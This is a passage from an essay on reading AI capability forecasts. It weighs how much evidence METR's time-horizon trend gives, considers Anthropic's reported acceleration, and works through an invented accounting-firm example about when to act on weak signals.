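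So even an error of that size would slow the trend by about a third, and growth would still be exponential. In METR's account of the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors similarly argues that errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. He is less sure about recent acceleration, since most of the longest tasks have no measured human completion times. METR's analysis choices also matter more now that the best models solve most of the tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress at the recent pace.

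Below the article on the website Transformer, a reader objected that the graph clearly contains some information, so the right update can't be zero. Witkin replied that he did mean zero. He thinks the graph has some signal, but too much noise to do better than a coin flip, except on whether AI is improving at software at all, which nobody doubts. The reader also pointed to similar trends in other fields. Witkin said those benchmarks can't confirm METR's result because they have the same problems, including guessed human times and developers who train for the tests. This is the double-counting argument again, and he is right that flawed measurements of the same kind are not independent.

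Noise moves a likelihood ratio toward 1 but doesn't by itself bring it all the way there. Suppose the chance of seeing a fast trend is 60% if agents will soon do week-long software projects and 40% if they won't, so the ratio is 1.5. Now suppose there is an even chance that the measure is worthless and would show a fast trend half the time regardless. The chances become 55% and 45%, and the ratio falls to about 1.2, which still moves the forecast slightly.

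Anyone who doesn't update on the trend at all also can't use it as evidence against bold forecasts, as Greenblatt used it after GPT-5. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's paper provided little information about AGI beyond evidence against the most aggressive predictions.

Witkin is nearly right about forecasts of most office work. For software with checkable results, a modest ratio seems fair. Agents have since completed very large projects of that kind outside METR's tasks, including the Bun port and the ones Greenblatt describes, and those successes don't depend on how METR timed people.

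### Whether waiting for strong evidence makes a forecaster late

A forecaster who waits for dependable, cheap and unaided performance before making a large revision won't be fooled by a demonstration, but will warn people too late, because those qualities usually appear last. A system succeeds once, then in other people's hands, and only later without help at a price that customers will pay, by which time the predicted capability has already arrived.

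The acceleration at Anthropic shows how long it can take for the evidence to come in. In May 2026, Todd judged from the public evidence, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell whether Claude Mythos was a sign of acceleration or a single jump caused by an unusually large training run. That was a fair reading, but six months later METR reported that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising at nearly twice the old rate for about a year.

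Outsiders could hardly have known sooner. Zvi notes that the released models alone still fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump at Mythos, and that the pattern fails only when unreleased models are included. KSL reports that METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Intermediate predictions let readers check a forecast against events long before its deadline. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt thought Anthropic's prediction was unlikely to come true. He gave the company some credit for making it, but wished it had also said what should happen along the way. He then tried to describe what the years before 2027 would have to look like for the prediction to come true.

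Some delay will remain, and forecasters can deal with it by separating revising a forecast from acting on it. They can revise on any evidence, however weak, as long as the size of the revision matches the strength of the evidence. Whether to act depends on what preparation requires and what would be lost by waiting, so people can have good reason to prepare for something they think will probably not happen.

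Take an accounting firm that could retrain its staff for $100,000. (These figures are invented.) If agents can do routine accounts dependably by the end of 2028, retraining now saves the firm $1 million, and otherwise it saves nothing. The firm could instead wait a year, by when it will know for certain, but retraining that late would save only $500,000. With *p* as the chance that the agents arrive:

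- expected gain from retraining now = *p* × $1,000,000 − $100,000
- expected gain from waiting = *p* × ($500,000 − $100,000)

Retraining now is better than waiting when *p* is above 16.7%. At a forecast of 12%, the firm gains $20,000 on average by retraining now and $48,000 by waiting, so it should wait. Then three weak signals arrive, with ratios of 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3 after allowing for their overlap, and the forecast rises to 20%. Retraining now is then worth $100,000 on average, against $80,000 for waiting. The firm should start retraining, even though it still thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the agents won't arrive in time and none of the three signals would have convinced a sceptic.

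If late retraining saved the full $1 million, waiting would always be at least as good as retraining early, because the firm would pay only when it needed to. Responding quickly to weak signals therefore makes the most sense where preparation takes a long time. Cheap steps also have lower thresholds than expensive ones, so the firm could run a $2,000 pilot on a forecast too low to justify retraining anyone.

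Lifland and colleagues apply similar reasoning to much larger stakes. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they are right about the danger, some action would be justified even if their probabilities were several times too high. But a large enough possible loss can justify almost any measure, however unlikely the loss is, so the forecast alone is not enough to decide whether to pause. That decision also depends on how much harm a pause would prevent, what would be lost by pausing, and whether companies and governments would comply.
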